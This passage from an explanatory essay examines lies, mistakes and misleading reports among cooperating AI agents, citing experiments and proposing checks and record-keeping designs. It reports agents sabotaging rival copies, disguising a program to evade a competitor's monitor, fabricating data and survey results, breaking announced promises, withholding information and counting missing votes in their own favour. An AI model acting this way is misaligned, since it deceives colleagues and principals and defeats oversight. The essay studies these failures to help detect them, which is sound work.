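An agent can also gain an advantage without saying anything false, for example by sabotaging a competitor. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of a Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon began sabotaging each other. Some of this involved deception about who had done what. Agents deployed malicious code disguised as a competitor's, which amounts to a false report about a third party, and a copy of Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that a competitor's monitoring program would leave it alone.

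Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. In several of these, they agreed to a performance contest between the languages. The agent told to use Rust had already reasoned that Rust would probably win, and it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others, and one reasoning trace included a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript gave up the program.

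Anthropic's account therefore confirms that the Rust agent proposed a comparison it expected to win, but the quoted reasoning contains no false claim about speed or about what anyone had agreed to. The agent did withhold its reason for choosing that comparison. This omission probably mattered under the earlier test of completeness, which is whether the hearers would have acted differently if told. If the other agents had known why the Rust agent favoured those measures, they might have asked for others. They would also have had grounds to consult the people who had asked for Go and TypeScript, whose instructions they dropped when they conceded.

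## Telling a lie from a mistake

The Rust agent wrote down why it favoured its measures. Most false reports come without such a note, so an auditor who has proved a report wrong often can't tell whether the agent lied. A lie is a statement that the agent believes is false and makes in order to be believed. Without evidence that the agent meant to deceive, its false statement is a confabulation.

*AI deception*, a paper on Ruhr University Bochum's website, quotes two definitions of deception that leave out intent. Under Tarsney's, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move the hearer further from what she would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. D's "Everyone agrees" was deceptive by this definition, whatever D intended. Under Dung's, the false belief must also serve the agent's goals and be the reason for the behaviour, which rules out a simple misreading.

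Tarsney's definition is enough to judge whether a report misled someone, but preventing another false report requires knowing what caused the first. An agent that misread B's reply may get it right on a second reading, but one that understood the reply and left out the condition would probably leave it out again.

### Four checks

Nobody can observe directly what an agent holds to be true, but four checks narrow down the possibilities.

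1. Was the truth in the agent's context when it made the report? If B's condition had dropped out at compaction, D could not have lied about it. D could still have claimed knowledge it lacked, as o3 did when it announced a survey result without opening the responses.
2. Does the agent's written reasoning record the truth? If D wrote "B wants tests, but mentioning that will delay us", it had understood the condition and chose to omit it.
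3. Does the error change when the incentive changes? A simple misreading should be about as common whether or not it helps the agent.
4. Do the errors run in both directions, or only towards the convenient one? A careless agent should turn some acceptances into refusals as well as the reverse.

The last check needs care because honest mistakes can also be one-sided. For example, a summary that drops conditions will turn conditional acceptances into unconditional ones, but almost never the reverse.

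It can also be hard to decide which direction of error is convenient for an agent. In the AI Village, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up landing pages for its online shop, until a fan wrote to say that none of this had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro erred in the opposite direction. According to Tekofsky, it blamed software bugs for its own trouble pressing buttons, and gave up. Its reports made its prospects look worse than they were, which didn't help it reach its goal but gave it a reason to stop. An auditor should define "convenient" before counting the errors.

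### What a gap between 30% and 10% shows

Suppose an experimenter has 100 frozen transcripts, and in each one a colleague has not plainly accepted a plan. An agent reports that colleague's position twice, in separate sessions. In one session, the task ends as soon as everyone agrees. In the other, it continues for the same number of steps whatever the agent reports. The agent falsely reports agreement in 30 transcripts when agreement ends the task and in 10 when it doesn't.

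The transcripts are the same, so the difference must come from the instructions or from chance. If chance played no part, at most 10 of the 30 false reports would have occurred without the incentive, so at least 20 depended on it. But chance matters with samples this small. If the two rates came from separate sets of 100 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap would run from about 9 to 31 points.

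The gap does not show that the agent knew those 20 reports were false. It may have stopped reading once it saw a way to finish, or interpreted an unclear reply to suit itself. Li and colleagues found such a bias even in uninvolved readers of negotiations. The remaining 10% may not all be honest mistakes, since the agent could have wanted to please the orchestrator in both sessions.

The experimenter could add a third session in which a refusal ends the task. If false refusals then became common, the agent would be leaning towards whatever let it finish. If false agreement stayed common, it would be leaning towards agreement itself. The experimenter could also ask the agent to quote the colleague's last message straight after each report. An agent that correctly quotes "only if we add tests" was able to retrieve the condition, although the question may have prompted it to read a message it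 had skipped.

Incentives affect how honest models are. Harvard's D3 research institute describes an experiment in which models that had to answer without reasoning first were honest about 80% of the time, and less often as the disadvantages of telling the truth grew. The experiment tested the honesty of recommendations, not of reports about colleagues.

### How an agent can be wrong without lying

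Lossy memory is probably the most common innocent explanation for a false report in long projects. Kozobarich explains that an agent can often catch an error within a session by checking the log of its actions. In a later session, if something is missing from the summary, the agent may invent a plausible explanation and treat it as fact from then on. Its colleagues may then write the invention into their own documents.

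Invented placeholders do similar damage. When o3 got stuck creating a Twitter account, it proposed a made-up name and password. A placeholder is harmless while it is labelled as invented, but a later summary may keep the name and drop the label. Tekofsky compared o3 with the other Village models and found that o3 alone often invented data and later forgot it was fake. Its placeholders were also unusually plausible. When asked to build a personal website, o3 invented a human called Alex Doe as its subject.

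An auditor who finds made-up data should trace it to its first appearance. If o3 labelled it "synthetic" there, as it did in one memory file, a later report that presents it as real may be an honest mistake. If o3 presented it as real from the start, forgetting can't explain the false report.

Agents also mix up who did what. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer, another charity, had tested the benefits tool's loading speed, when a fellow agent, o3, had run the test. Sonnet 4.5 may have simply confused the two names in a crowded memory. But the mistake was also convenient, because a test by a charity impresses other charities more than a test by an agent.

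An agent that reads silence as consent may sincerely think the team works that way. The o3 leadership vote shows why the fourth check is useful here. o3 counted missing votes in its own favour. A sincere believer in that rule would also count them when that meant losing the post, but one vote can't show whether o3 would have done so.

### Stated intent in the AI Village

Tekofsky wrote that, after running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, the Village team had not noticed any agent say in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lie. She suggested that the most obvious explanation for cases such as Heifer's rejection is "doublethink", in which a model seems to hold contradictory beliefs without noticing.

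Claude Opus 4.1 fits this description. Its memory contained notes of both the rejection and the supposed endorsement, but that doesn't show it ever compared them. A researcher could show the agent both notes, ask which was correct, and then have it write another email. If the agent said the rejection was correct but still claimed an endorsement in the email, doublethink would be a much less plausible explanation.

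The team later found the direct evidence it had lacked. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the team reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information. That is about one in 1,700, but it isn't a rate of lying. Many of the summaries presumably come from moments when the agent had nothing to report, which lowers the share. Some of the 64 may also not be lies, since an agent can intend to make up placeholder data without intending to deceive anyone.

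### Plans to say one thing and do another

Experimenters can ask agents what they intend to do, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did before every decision in *When Agents Lie*. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding announcement to the group about what it would do, and then chose an action after seeing all the announcements.

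In one game, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner who eats it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gains $3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gains $2. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner pays a fifth of the $16 bill and gains $6.80, while the others gain $1.80 each. Each diner therefore benefits if the others believe a promise to order the cheap dish and order it themselves.

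GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in this game. The researchers checked whether each broken announcement already differed from the agent's private plan. In the games where agents broke their word most often, more than 90% of the broken announcements did. In those cases, the agent had written down one intention and announced another, which is much better evidence of deliberate deception than a false statement alone. This evidence covers what agents said about their own intentions, not what they said about their colleagues' positions.

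The 90% figure doesn't apply to every game. In the detailed results, agents broke announcements in 17 combinations of model and game. More than 90% of the broken announcements were planned in seven of these combinations, and less than half were planned in four. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody gives up a small reward, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were planned. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 61.9% of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, but none in a game that rewarded everyone according to the least effort anyone made.

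Planned mismatches were not always selfish either. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements in the diners' game, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Groups of Llama agents averaged $2.99 each, almost the full benefit of cooperation, so their false announcements did not exploit anyone.

The instructions may have encouraged planning. They told each agent to maximise its outcome, then asked what it planned to do and, separately, what it would say in public. Asking both questions invites an agent to consider giving different answers. The software also reminded the agent of its plan before the final choice, which made it easier to follow through. Shi and colleagues call the planning self-reported and warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

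*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis, describes an earlier experiment that used similar games without the planning stage. Nine models received an announcement that the researchers had written for them and then chose an action. They broke the announced promise in 56.6% of scenarios. An LLM judge scored the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. Most models, in the majority of their cases, didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were departing from the announcement. GPT-5 mini didn't mention the announcement at all in 83.3% of its cases. The two experiments also differ in who wrote the promise, and an agent may not treat someone else's promise as its own. But the contrast suggests that how much deliberate deception researchers find depends partly on how they test for it.

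### Does the protocol create the planning?

Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested this suspicion in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, using a simulation without compulsory announcements. Four GPT-5.4 agents had to keep a settlement supplied with food and water for ten rounds. Each saw only what happened in its own region. Every round, an agent wrote a private plan and could send one public and one private message. It then moved, gathered supplies, deposited them or stayed put. The instructions mentioned neither honesty nor deception.

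In some groups, all four agents aimed to keep the settlement alive. In others, each tried to finish with the most resources. Mixed groups had two cooperative agents, one competitor and one agent that had to visit every region. The researchers ran 50 simulations of each kind, which gave 6,000 observations, each of one agent in one round.

Cooperative agents had the highest rate of deceptive messages, but their deception was mostly unplanned, while competing agents mostly planned theirs. The table shows both results. It also shows how often agents that planned to deceive in a round sent a deceptive message, a rate derived from the published figures.

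| Group | Messages labelled deceptive | Rounds with planned deception | Planned, with a deceptive message | Rounds with unplanned deception |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All cooperative | 28.65% | 4.75% | 1.8% | 20.10% |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 10.15% | 1.5% | 12.20% |
| All competitive | 21.65% | 24.65% | 1.8% | 6.15% |

The fourth column is small because most planned deception involved no deceptive message. Among competitors, 92.9% of rounds with planned deception contained none. If an agent's plan expressed an intention to withhold information and it then sent nothing, the judge counted the round as planned deception. Silence without a written reason counted as neither planned nor unplanned deception, so silence could add only to the planned total.

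Excluding the silent and truthful rounds, planned deception was about equally rare in all three groups, and unplanned deception was more common than planned deception in each. Competition increased planned withholding. Whether withholding counts as deception depends on what the agents owed each other. A competitor that kept quiet about a gold deposit did not lie, and nobody had told it to share.

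The definition of a deceptive message also makes it harder to judge relayed reports. The researchers compared each message with what its sender had personally observed, not with the true state of the world. If an agent accurately passed on a colleague's news about a region it had never visited, they labelled the message a fabrication. Shi calls this a deliberate choice, but it means the 28.65% includes an unknown number of true second-hand reports. A vague word could also count as deceptive, such as "some" when the agent had seen five or more units.

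This may explain part of the surprising result for cooperative agents. They sent 0.86 messages per round on average, against 0.41 for competitors, so they had more news to pass on. Fabrications also rose from 5–15% of messages in the first round to 31–41% in the last. Shi links the rise to growing pressure on the settlement but acknowledges that other things changed over the rounds. Ordinary relaying could also have contributed, because agents had no messages from colleagues to repeat at the start. Researchers could settle this by relabelling the fabrications according to whether a colleague had supplied the information.

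The simulation shows that agents who don't have to announce anything often keep quiet instead of planning a false statement, but it doesn't show that the protocol in *When Agents Lie* caused the lies found there. Those agents could have announced their real plans, and some learned to. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played the diners' game together, both at first promised to order cheaply but ordered the expensive dish. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. The two experiments also used different models and games, so a proper comparison would keep the game fixed and make the announcement compulsory in only half the runs.

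Counting silence separately matters for newer models too. In *Four Bridges* (2026), only one agent in a game knows which room is deadly. Claude Opus 5 proposed the deadly room to another agent in 90% of runs, and Claude Fable 5 in 82%. Grok 4.6 more often withheld the danger (69%), a category that covers both staying silent and endorsing a plan that put an agent in the deadly room. Endorsing such a plan seems much closer to lying than silence does, so even a separate category for withholding can combine different kinds of conduct.

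### Withholding with nothing to gain

Agents sometimes withhold information even when they lose nothing by sharing it and have been told to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a team whose tasks each required four pieces of information. A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked, and lost nothing by sending them. Their instructions were to cooperate and maximise the team's total revenue.

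A team that followed the obvious strategy completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of that, and the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To separate unwillingness from inability, Yadav and colleagues had software handle one side of the exchange at a time. When the software answered every request, o3 reached 94.9%, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When the software made every request and o3 only had to answer, the score was 15.2%.

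They then applied something like the third check by paying agents $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece they shared. o3's output nearly tripled. This suggests the agents could have shared all along, but the bonus may have worked partly as a hint about what to do. Explaining the best strategy without paying a bonus raised o3's output by 83% and helped GPT-5 mini more than the bonus did. So a change in behaviour after an incentive doesn't prove a motive unless a plain instruction fails to produce the same change.

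The results for o3-mini are harder to attribute to unwillingness. In the ordinary version it answered 94.6% of requests, yet its output fell from 50.4% to 17.2% of the maximum when the software made the requests for it. An agent that was only unwilling to help should not do so much worse when its colleagues ask for the right things. Perhaps o3-mini could not handle so many automatic requests.

o3's written thoughts leave less doubt. Explicit talk of withholding or bargaining appeared in 39.3% of them, and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one, o3 described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. The study measured whether agents passed on facts, not whether they misreported anyone's position, and an agent that openly refuses to share has told no lie. But a colleague that receives no answer can't tell whether the agent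 lacks the information or is keeping it back.

### How far to trust written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning is most useful when it states a fact, gives a motive for hiding it, and comes before a report that contradicts it. Such reasoning shows that the agent had processed the truth, so the false report is unlikely to be an innocent misreading. It doesn't prove that the stated motive caused the report, because models can write reasons that justify a choice but didn't cause it. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this about o3's bargaining language, but they think the language is informative because it is consistent across runs.

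In an experiment Harvard D3 describes, models recommended the honest option more often when they had to reason first, and longer reasoning strengthened the effect. But most of the improvement did not seem to come from the content of the reasoning. If that is right, reading the reasoning won't fully explain why one model was honest, and may not explain why another was dishonest.

We can conclude even less from missing evidence of intent. Most of the broken promises in the one-shot games came with no sign that the agent had noticed it was breaking them, so a monitor looking for deceptive reasoning would have missed them. Sometimes the text records a purpose but not whether the claim is true. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up engagement figures for the puzzle game, its reasoning described them as "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". This description shows why it wanted the numbers,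 but not whether it registered that it was inventing them.

In the settlement simulation, about 94% of the cases that a keyword search flagged as planned deception were false alarms. For example, an agent that writes "I'll be strategic about sharing" may only be deciding which message is worth sending. The researchers replaced the search with an LLM judge that counted a case as planned deception only if the agent's later actions matched the plan. Shi puts the judge's false positives below 5%.

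If D left no written reasoning about B's condition, an auditor can still rerun the report with a different incentive. The reruns would show what usually influences D, but they couldn't show what D intended in the original report.

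## Deciding whether to believe another agent's report

The orchestrator that reads "Everyone agrees" can't wait for an auditor to rerun D's report. It has to decide whether to start the rewrite or ask the other agents first. If it doubted every report, it would have to question every agent and repeat finished work, which would leave little reason to have a team, but believing every report would let one agent's mistake spread to the whole team. It should trust a report more when the reporter is reliable, when several separate sources support the report, and when a mistake would do little damage.

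### Counting sources

Suppose the orchestrator wants to know whether B has accepted the plan as it stands. Before hearing any reports, it considers acceptance as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each reporter is right 80% of the time, whether or not B has accepted. A report of acceptance is four times as likely if B has accepted (80%) as if B hasn't (20%), so one such report multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

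If A, C and D each read B's message separately and make mistakes independently, their three reports of acceptance multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, which raises the probability to 98.5%. But if A and C only repeat what D told them, and would have repeated it whether or not it was true, their messages add no evidence and the probability stays at 80%. It should be lower than that if D's account had already passed through several agents.

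The orchestrator often can't tell whether matching reports come from copying or independent reading. If the two seem equally likely, three matching reports are much weaker evidence than they appear to be.

| What the orchestrator hears | Probability that B has accepted |
|---|---:|
| One report of acceptance | 80% |
| Three independent reports of acceptance | 98.5% |
| Three copies of one report | 80% |
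| Three matching reports, with an even chance that they are copies | 86% |
| Two independent reports of acceptance and one to the contrary | 80% |

The difference can change whether the orchestrator should ask B before starting. Suppose that starting without B's acceptance would waste ten hours of work, and that asking B takes one hour. If the probability that B has accepted is 80%, starting immediately wastes two hours on average, so the orchestrator should ask. If it is 98.5%, the average waste is about nine minutes, so the orchestrator should start. An orchestrator that mistakes three copies of one report for three independent reports will therefore start when it should have asked.

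These figures assume even starting odds. If agents accept one plan in five without conditions, the odds start at 1 to 4, and one report of acceptance raises them only to even.

Real reporters are also unlikely to be equally reliable in both directions. The invented reporter that described 200 positions recognised 118 of 120 real acceptances but also reported 26 of the other 80 positions as acceptances, so its "accepted" multiplies the odds of a real acceptance by only about three. It reported "not accepted" for 54 of the 80 (67.5%) but for only 2 of the 120 (1.67%), which divides those odds by about forty, so its bad news is much stronger evidence than its good news.

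### Separate agents, the same mistake

Agents can make the same mistake without ever exchanging messages. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) built social media feeds from true posts, arranged to suggest a rumour that the posts did not establish. Five analyst agents separately interpreted the same feed and then judged whether it supported the rumour.

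In one feed about the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, early posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the scene and later posts reported his death. All five analysts accepted that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't establish the order of the deaths. A judge agent that reviewed their reports alongside the feed also accepted this claim. Across 1,090 rumours, agents still accepted the unsupported claim more than half the time after a majority vote or a judge's review.

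All five analysts had read the same feed, so their agreement mostly shows how persuasive the feed was. Someone who treated them as independent reporters, each 80% reliable, would put the odds that they were right at 1,024 to 1. These agents were judging public events, not a colleague's position, but a team could make the same mistake. If B writes about refund tests and then mentions starting on Monday, A, C and D might each infer from this that B has accepted the plan.

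Agents that run on the same model also tend to do the same things. When Anthropic started 30 such agents at once and had them build a game, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different contexts and often different models. A second opinion from a copy of the same model is therefore probably less useful than one from another model. But another model can also be misled, as models from several developers were by the feeds Hu and colleagues built. Asking B would be better than either.

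### A lying scout and a lone witness

An Anthropic experiment published in August 2026 tested whether an agent could work out that a source was unreliable. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of the world, such as the speed of a certain route, and their parts overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the agent's decisions. The agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, and nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable.

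Anthropic compared the listener's choices with two fixed strategies, one that believed every scout and one that excluded the lying scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two strategies. As the lying scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85.

The listener could catch the liar only because the reports overlapped. In the billing example, only D collects the replies, so if D misreported B's view, the orchestrator would have heard nothing that contradicts it.

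In a separate experiment, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The evidence all four shared favoured the worse option, but private facts held by individual agents showed that the other was better. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 groups, but in only 17% to 36% with groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. For most models, group discussion led to worse results than tossing a coin, which would have been right half the time.

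The votes don't show where these groups went wrong. The agent with the decisive fact may never have mentioned it, or may have dropped it once the others seemed to agree, as people often do in such experiments. The others may also have heard it and given it too little weight, which is the only one of the three explanations that involves a failure to believe a colleague.

Anthropic argues that simply making agents more trusting or more sceptical would fix one problem and worsen the other. An agent told to side with the majority would soon ignore the lying scout, but also the colleague who is the only one who knows a fact that should change everybody's mind. An agent told to take lone dissenters seriously would listen to both.

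However, an agent could try to distinguish the two situations by checking whether colleagues with access to the same facts contradict the report. Other scouts had seen the same thing as the lying scout, and their reports contradicted its reports. In the groups, nobody could contradict the private fact because only one agent had it. The other three agents preferred the worse option because of evidence they all shared, which should count once, however many of them cite it. Such a contradiction is therefore a good reason to discount a report, and the mere fact that it comes from one agent is a much weaker reason. This check wouldn't catch a liar that invents things only it could have seen.

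Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, which suggests that a model can learn to tell the two situations apart. Anthropic adds that every model it tested understood in the abstract that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but they weren't disposed to act on this without prompting.

### Hearing the same claim again

Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, examined what happens when a false claim appears many times in one conversation. The agents were scheduling a meeting in Terrarium, a test environment where agents coordinate through shared message boards, and some of them were hostile and falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. Chidichimo took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked the agents again with different messages removed.

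| What the agent could read | False answers |
|---|---:|
| The whole conversation | 58% |
| Everything except the single most important message | 50% |
| The conversation with randomly chosen messages removed | 41% |
| The conversation with the selected messages removed | 2% |

Correct answers rose from 18% to 80% after the selected messages were removed, which were 8.2 of 16.8 on average. The random removals took out the same number. Removing only the most important message helped less than removing half the conversation at random, because the remaining messages still contained the claim.

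To select the messages, Chidichimo had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, score how strongly a set of messages supported the false answer. This score, *h*, is the base-2 logarithm of the odds of the false answer against the true one, kept between 0 and 4. If M is the whole conversation, then:

- the necessity of a message is the support lost without it, *h*(M) − *h*(M without the message);
- its sufficiency is the support it provides alone, *h*(the message) − *h*(no messages).

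If several messages each persuade the agent that the participant is away, they all have high sufficiency and low necessity. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each looks harmless. Chidichimo found this redundant pattern in 188 of the 220 cases. On the same logarithmic scale, an independent report that is 80% reliable should add 2, and a copy of an earlier report should add nothing.

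These agents believed the claim less firmly than their first answers suggested. All of them had accepted it before, but with the whole conversation in front of them, their starting rate of repeating the false answer was only 58%.

Chidichimo's method finds the messages that support an answer, whether or not the answer is right, so a receiver can't use it to find out what is true. In recorded games of Among Us, where players try to identify hidden impostors, removing such messages cut votes against a correctly identified impostor from 92% to 54%. The method is more useful to an auditor who already knows that a report was false and wants to know which messages kept other agents believing it. A receiver can instead treat messages with a common origin as one report, but only if it knows where each message came from.

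Agents can also agree on a wrong answer when none of them is lying. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents began divided four to three on a question about spiders, with confidence between 55% and 63%. Over the following rounds they repeatedly saw one plausible but weak explanation and settled on the wrong answer. One agent that had switched sides was by then 80% confident. Another gave "convergent explanations" as its reason, so it was treating the group's agreement as further evidence for the explanation that had produced that agreement.

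### Colleagues that exist only in the prompt

When D reports that everyone agrees, the orchestrator sees only the report. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested how much such a claim can influence a model's answer. Three models had to find an ID number by linking three facts scattered through a system log. Every prompt also contained a wrong ID, presented as an unverified guess. Some versions added that a team of named AI models would review the answer and had already agreed unanimously on the wrong ID.

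The researchers surrounded this puzzle with text from existing benchmarks but did not score the benchmarks' own tasks. With text from SWE-bench, a collection of software problems, GPT-5.4 found the right ID in every trial when the prompt included no reviewers. When the prompt named one reviewer but attributed no opinion to it, GPT-5.4 was right 97% of the time. When the prompt included a claim that two reviewers agreed on the wrong ID, GPT-5.4 was right in 23% of trials and gave that wrong ID in 74%. Under the same conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell to 83%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes.

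Shehata and Li place GPT-5.4's breaking point at two reviewers. But going from one reviewer to two also introduced the claim that they agreed on the wrong ID. A single reviewer endorsing that ID might have lowered accuracy as much, but the experiment didn't test this. Adding reviewers beyond two didn't lower accuracy further, and with five it recovered to 37%. Accuracy could also fall without any claim of agreement. When the surrounding text was chat conversations, it fell from 98% to 25% once the prompt named a reviewer with no opinion.

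The reviewers were invented, so the models read fixed text and couldn't ask them for reasons, as an agent on a working team could. Shehata and Li answer that live agents also receive one another's words as text. This is a fair defence when an agent is told that "everyone agrees", because it usually hasn't seen the agreement form. A more serious problem is that the claim about the reviewers came from the same prompt that set the task, so GPT-5.4 may have deferred to whoever wrote its instructions rather than to its peers.

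The experiment also bears on how to tell a lie from a mistake. An LLM judge scored how many of the log's three facts GPT-5.4 cited in its reasoning, from 1 for none to 5 for all. With two reviewers and the SWE-bench text, the average score was 3.4. Even if every correct answer scored 5, the other responses must have averaged about 2.9, so GPT-5.4 often cited some of the evidence and still failed to give the right ID. Shehata and Li go too far in describing this as computing the right answer and deliberately reporting a false one, because a model can cite part of the evidence without having worked out the answer.

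### Whose agreement counts

Agents give some colleagues more weight than others, sometimes for poor reasons. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with seven identical wrong answers from supposed peers. The models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials. This rate rose to 16.7% when the prompt placed the peers in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it placed them in another group.

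Even when the group labels were arbitrary, models assigned to "Group Blue" adopted the wrong answer of a unanimous "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time. Human peers were an exception among outsiders. Models adopted their wrong answers 11.8% of the time, and the difference from 13.3% could be due to chance.

Ignoring outsiders looks like good judgement here only because the peers were always wrong. The models hadn't checked the outsiders' answer, and an agent with the same habit on a real team might dismiss a correct report just because of its sender's label.

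In Solomon Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The models in this study mostly didn't respond that way. An ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference, and when a correct outsider contradicted a wrong majority from the model's own group, conformity rose to 21.4%. An agent that points out a false agreement might therefore strengthen it if the team has members from several developers.

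When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, conformity halved to 6.7% and most of the group effects disappeared. Earlier studies summarised in *CONCAT* (2026) found that larger models, and models that start with a confident answer of their own, are also better at resisting peers who are wrong.

### Refusing to act on a relayed message

An agent can decline to act on a report until it hears from the source, without either believing or rejecting the report. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in the AI Village on 6 August 2026, when Opus 4.5 relayed crthpl's request that Opus 4.6 send all its mana to its creditor. floomf2653 quotes the refusal and links to the moment in the Village's replay. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a profile with a summary written by a Claude model, also describes relayed demands for Opus 4.6's mana and adds that Opus 4.6 verified identities by email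 headers. The two accounts presumably draw on the same log, so they shouldn't count as two sources.

Opus 4.6's caution was reasonable, even though Opus 4.5 had relayed the request accurately. Opus 4.6 had no way to judge the request from the relay alone, and half an hour earlier someone had broken into its account and taken most of its mana. It also kept the conversation open by inviting crthpl to email it. Opus 4.6 had earlier accepted the loan itself through the same relay. Taking money perhaps seemed less risky than sending it, though the loan left it with a debt it struggled to repay.

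Agents in the Village usually agree to each other's requests. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that Opus 4.6 agreed to 79% of the 108 requests other agents made of it, while Opus 4.5 agreed to 96% of 263. These were requests for work or help, so the rates only suggest how readily each agent would believe a report.

Over the next day, the team's caution became less useful. GLM-5.2 announced a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" and told the others to be careful about relaying anything more from crthpl. After that, the agents treated nearly every message about the loan as part of the campaign. When one user sent 5,000 mana and asked Opus 4.6 to repay the loan with it, they counted that as pressure too. Their later draft post described the same payment as the community restoring Opus 4.6's balance.

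The same team readily believed Opus 4.5's false report that someone had impersonated it. floomf2653 argues that GLM-5.2 accepted the claim because it fitted the pattern GLM-5.2 was already looking for. The agents did not ask Opus 4.5 for proof, although they had asked for it from strangers whose messages were genuine. They could have checked the claim against Opus 4.5's log of sent messages.

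## Setting up reports so that they can be checked

A team can make checking routine by deciding beforehand what a report must contain and where the evidence for it goes.

### Recording positions

The simplest measure is a shared table with a row for each agent, which only that agent can change. D can read B's position there and pass it on, but can't enter it for B. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) illustrates the difference with a football match. A referee's call makes something a foul, whereas a fan who posts "foul" online can only inform or misinform other people. Likewise, B's entry establishes its position, while D can only report that position, accurately or not.

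Each agent has to update its row in the table whenever it changes its mind, and the software has to enforce the permissions. Rows also go out of date, since an agent can forget to withdraw an acceptance just as it can forget to mark a task as completed. Anyone who breaks into an agent's account can also fill in its row.

If an entry says only "accepted", readers can't tell which proposal the agent meant. Each acceptance should therefore name a version and link to the agent's own message. Agents from different companies can add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that stops matching if anyone edits the text. But even correcting a spelling mistake creates a new version, which everyone has to accept again. A signature also doesn't prove that the agent understood the text. Repeating the plan back, as the successful CooperBench pairs did, is better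 evidence of understanding.

Every row should start at "no answer" and stay there until its owner changes it. A team with a no-objection rule can still go ahead after a deadline, but C's row should then read "no answer by 5 p.m." Later readers can then see that the team went ahead under the rule and that C never took a position. Waiting for explicit answers causes delays, which get longer as the team grows. If each agent has a 95% chance of answering within an hour, independently of the others, a team of four will have all its answers within the hour in 81% of cases, but a team of sixteen in only 44%.

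### Evidence for "done"

A completion report should come with a diff, which lists the lines the agent changed, and the result of a test run on the same version of the code. Software should run the tests and attach the result, because an agent might paste in an old one. Comparing version numbers would catch mismatches like GPT-5.6 Sol's in *AgentSWE*. These checks take computing time and are only as reliable as the tests.

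Agents from different companies can exchange status reports through A2A, a protocol that Google published in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, says that more than 150 organisations support it. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* reference page lists the states a task can be in, such as submitted, working, completed, failed, rejected or waiting for input. "Completed" means that the task finished successfully. But A2A does not describe what an agent does inside its own process, so the state alone gives the receiver no evidence of the work.

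According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, programs also can't subscribe to updates on a task that has ended, so a later correction has to reach them some other way. The listed states don't include one for conditionally accepting a proposal. That is reasonable in a protocol for tasks, but a team still needs a separate table of positions.

### The origin of a claim

A receiver that knows where each claim came from can tell whether three matching reports come from three witnesses or are copies of one report. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports that honest agents may keep relaying false evidence even after the agent that introduced it has left the group. It recommends that designers separate first-hand evidence from repeated relaying.

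Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested what happens when agents receive a claim's origin along with the claim. They passed short factual claims, which the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted, down a chain of five agents, each writing a summary for the next. In one version the agents received only the text, and in the other they also received the claim's status, source, evidence and history in separate fields.

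| Chain of five agents | Meaning unchanged, text only | Meaning unchanged, with origin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model throughout | 63% | 97% |
| Five different models | 31% | 96% |

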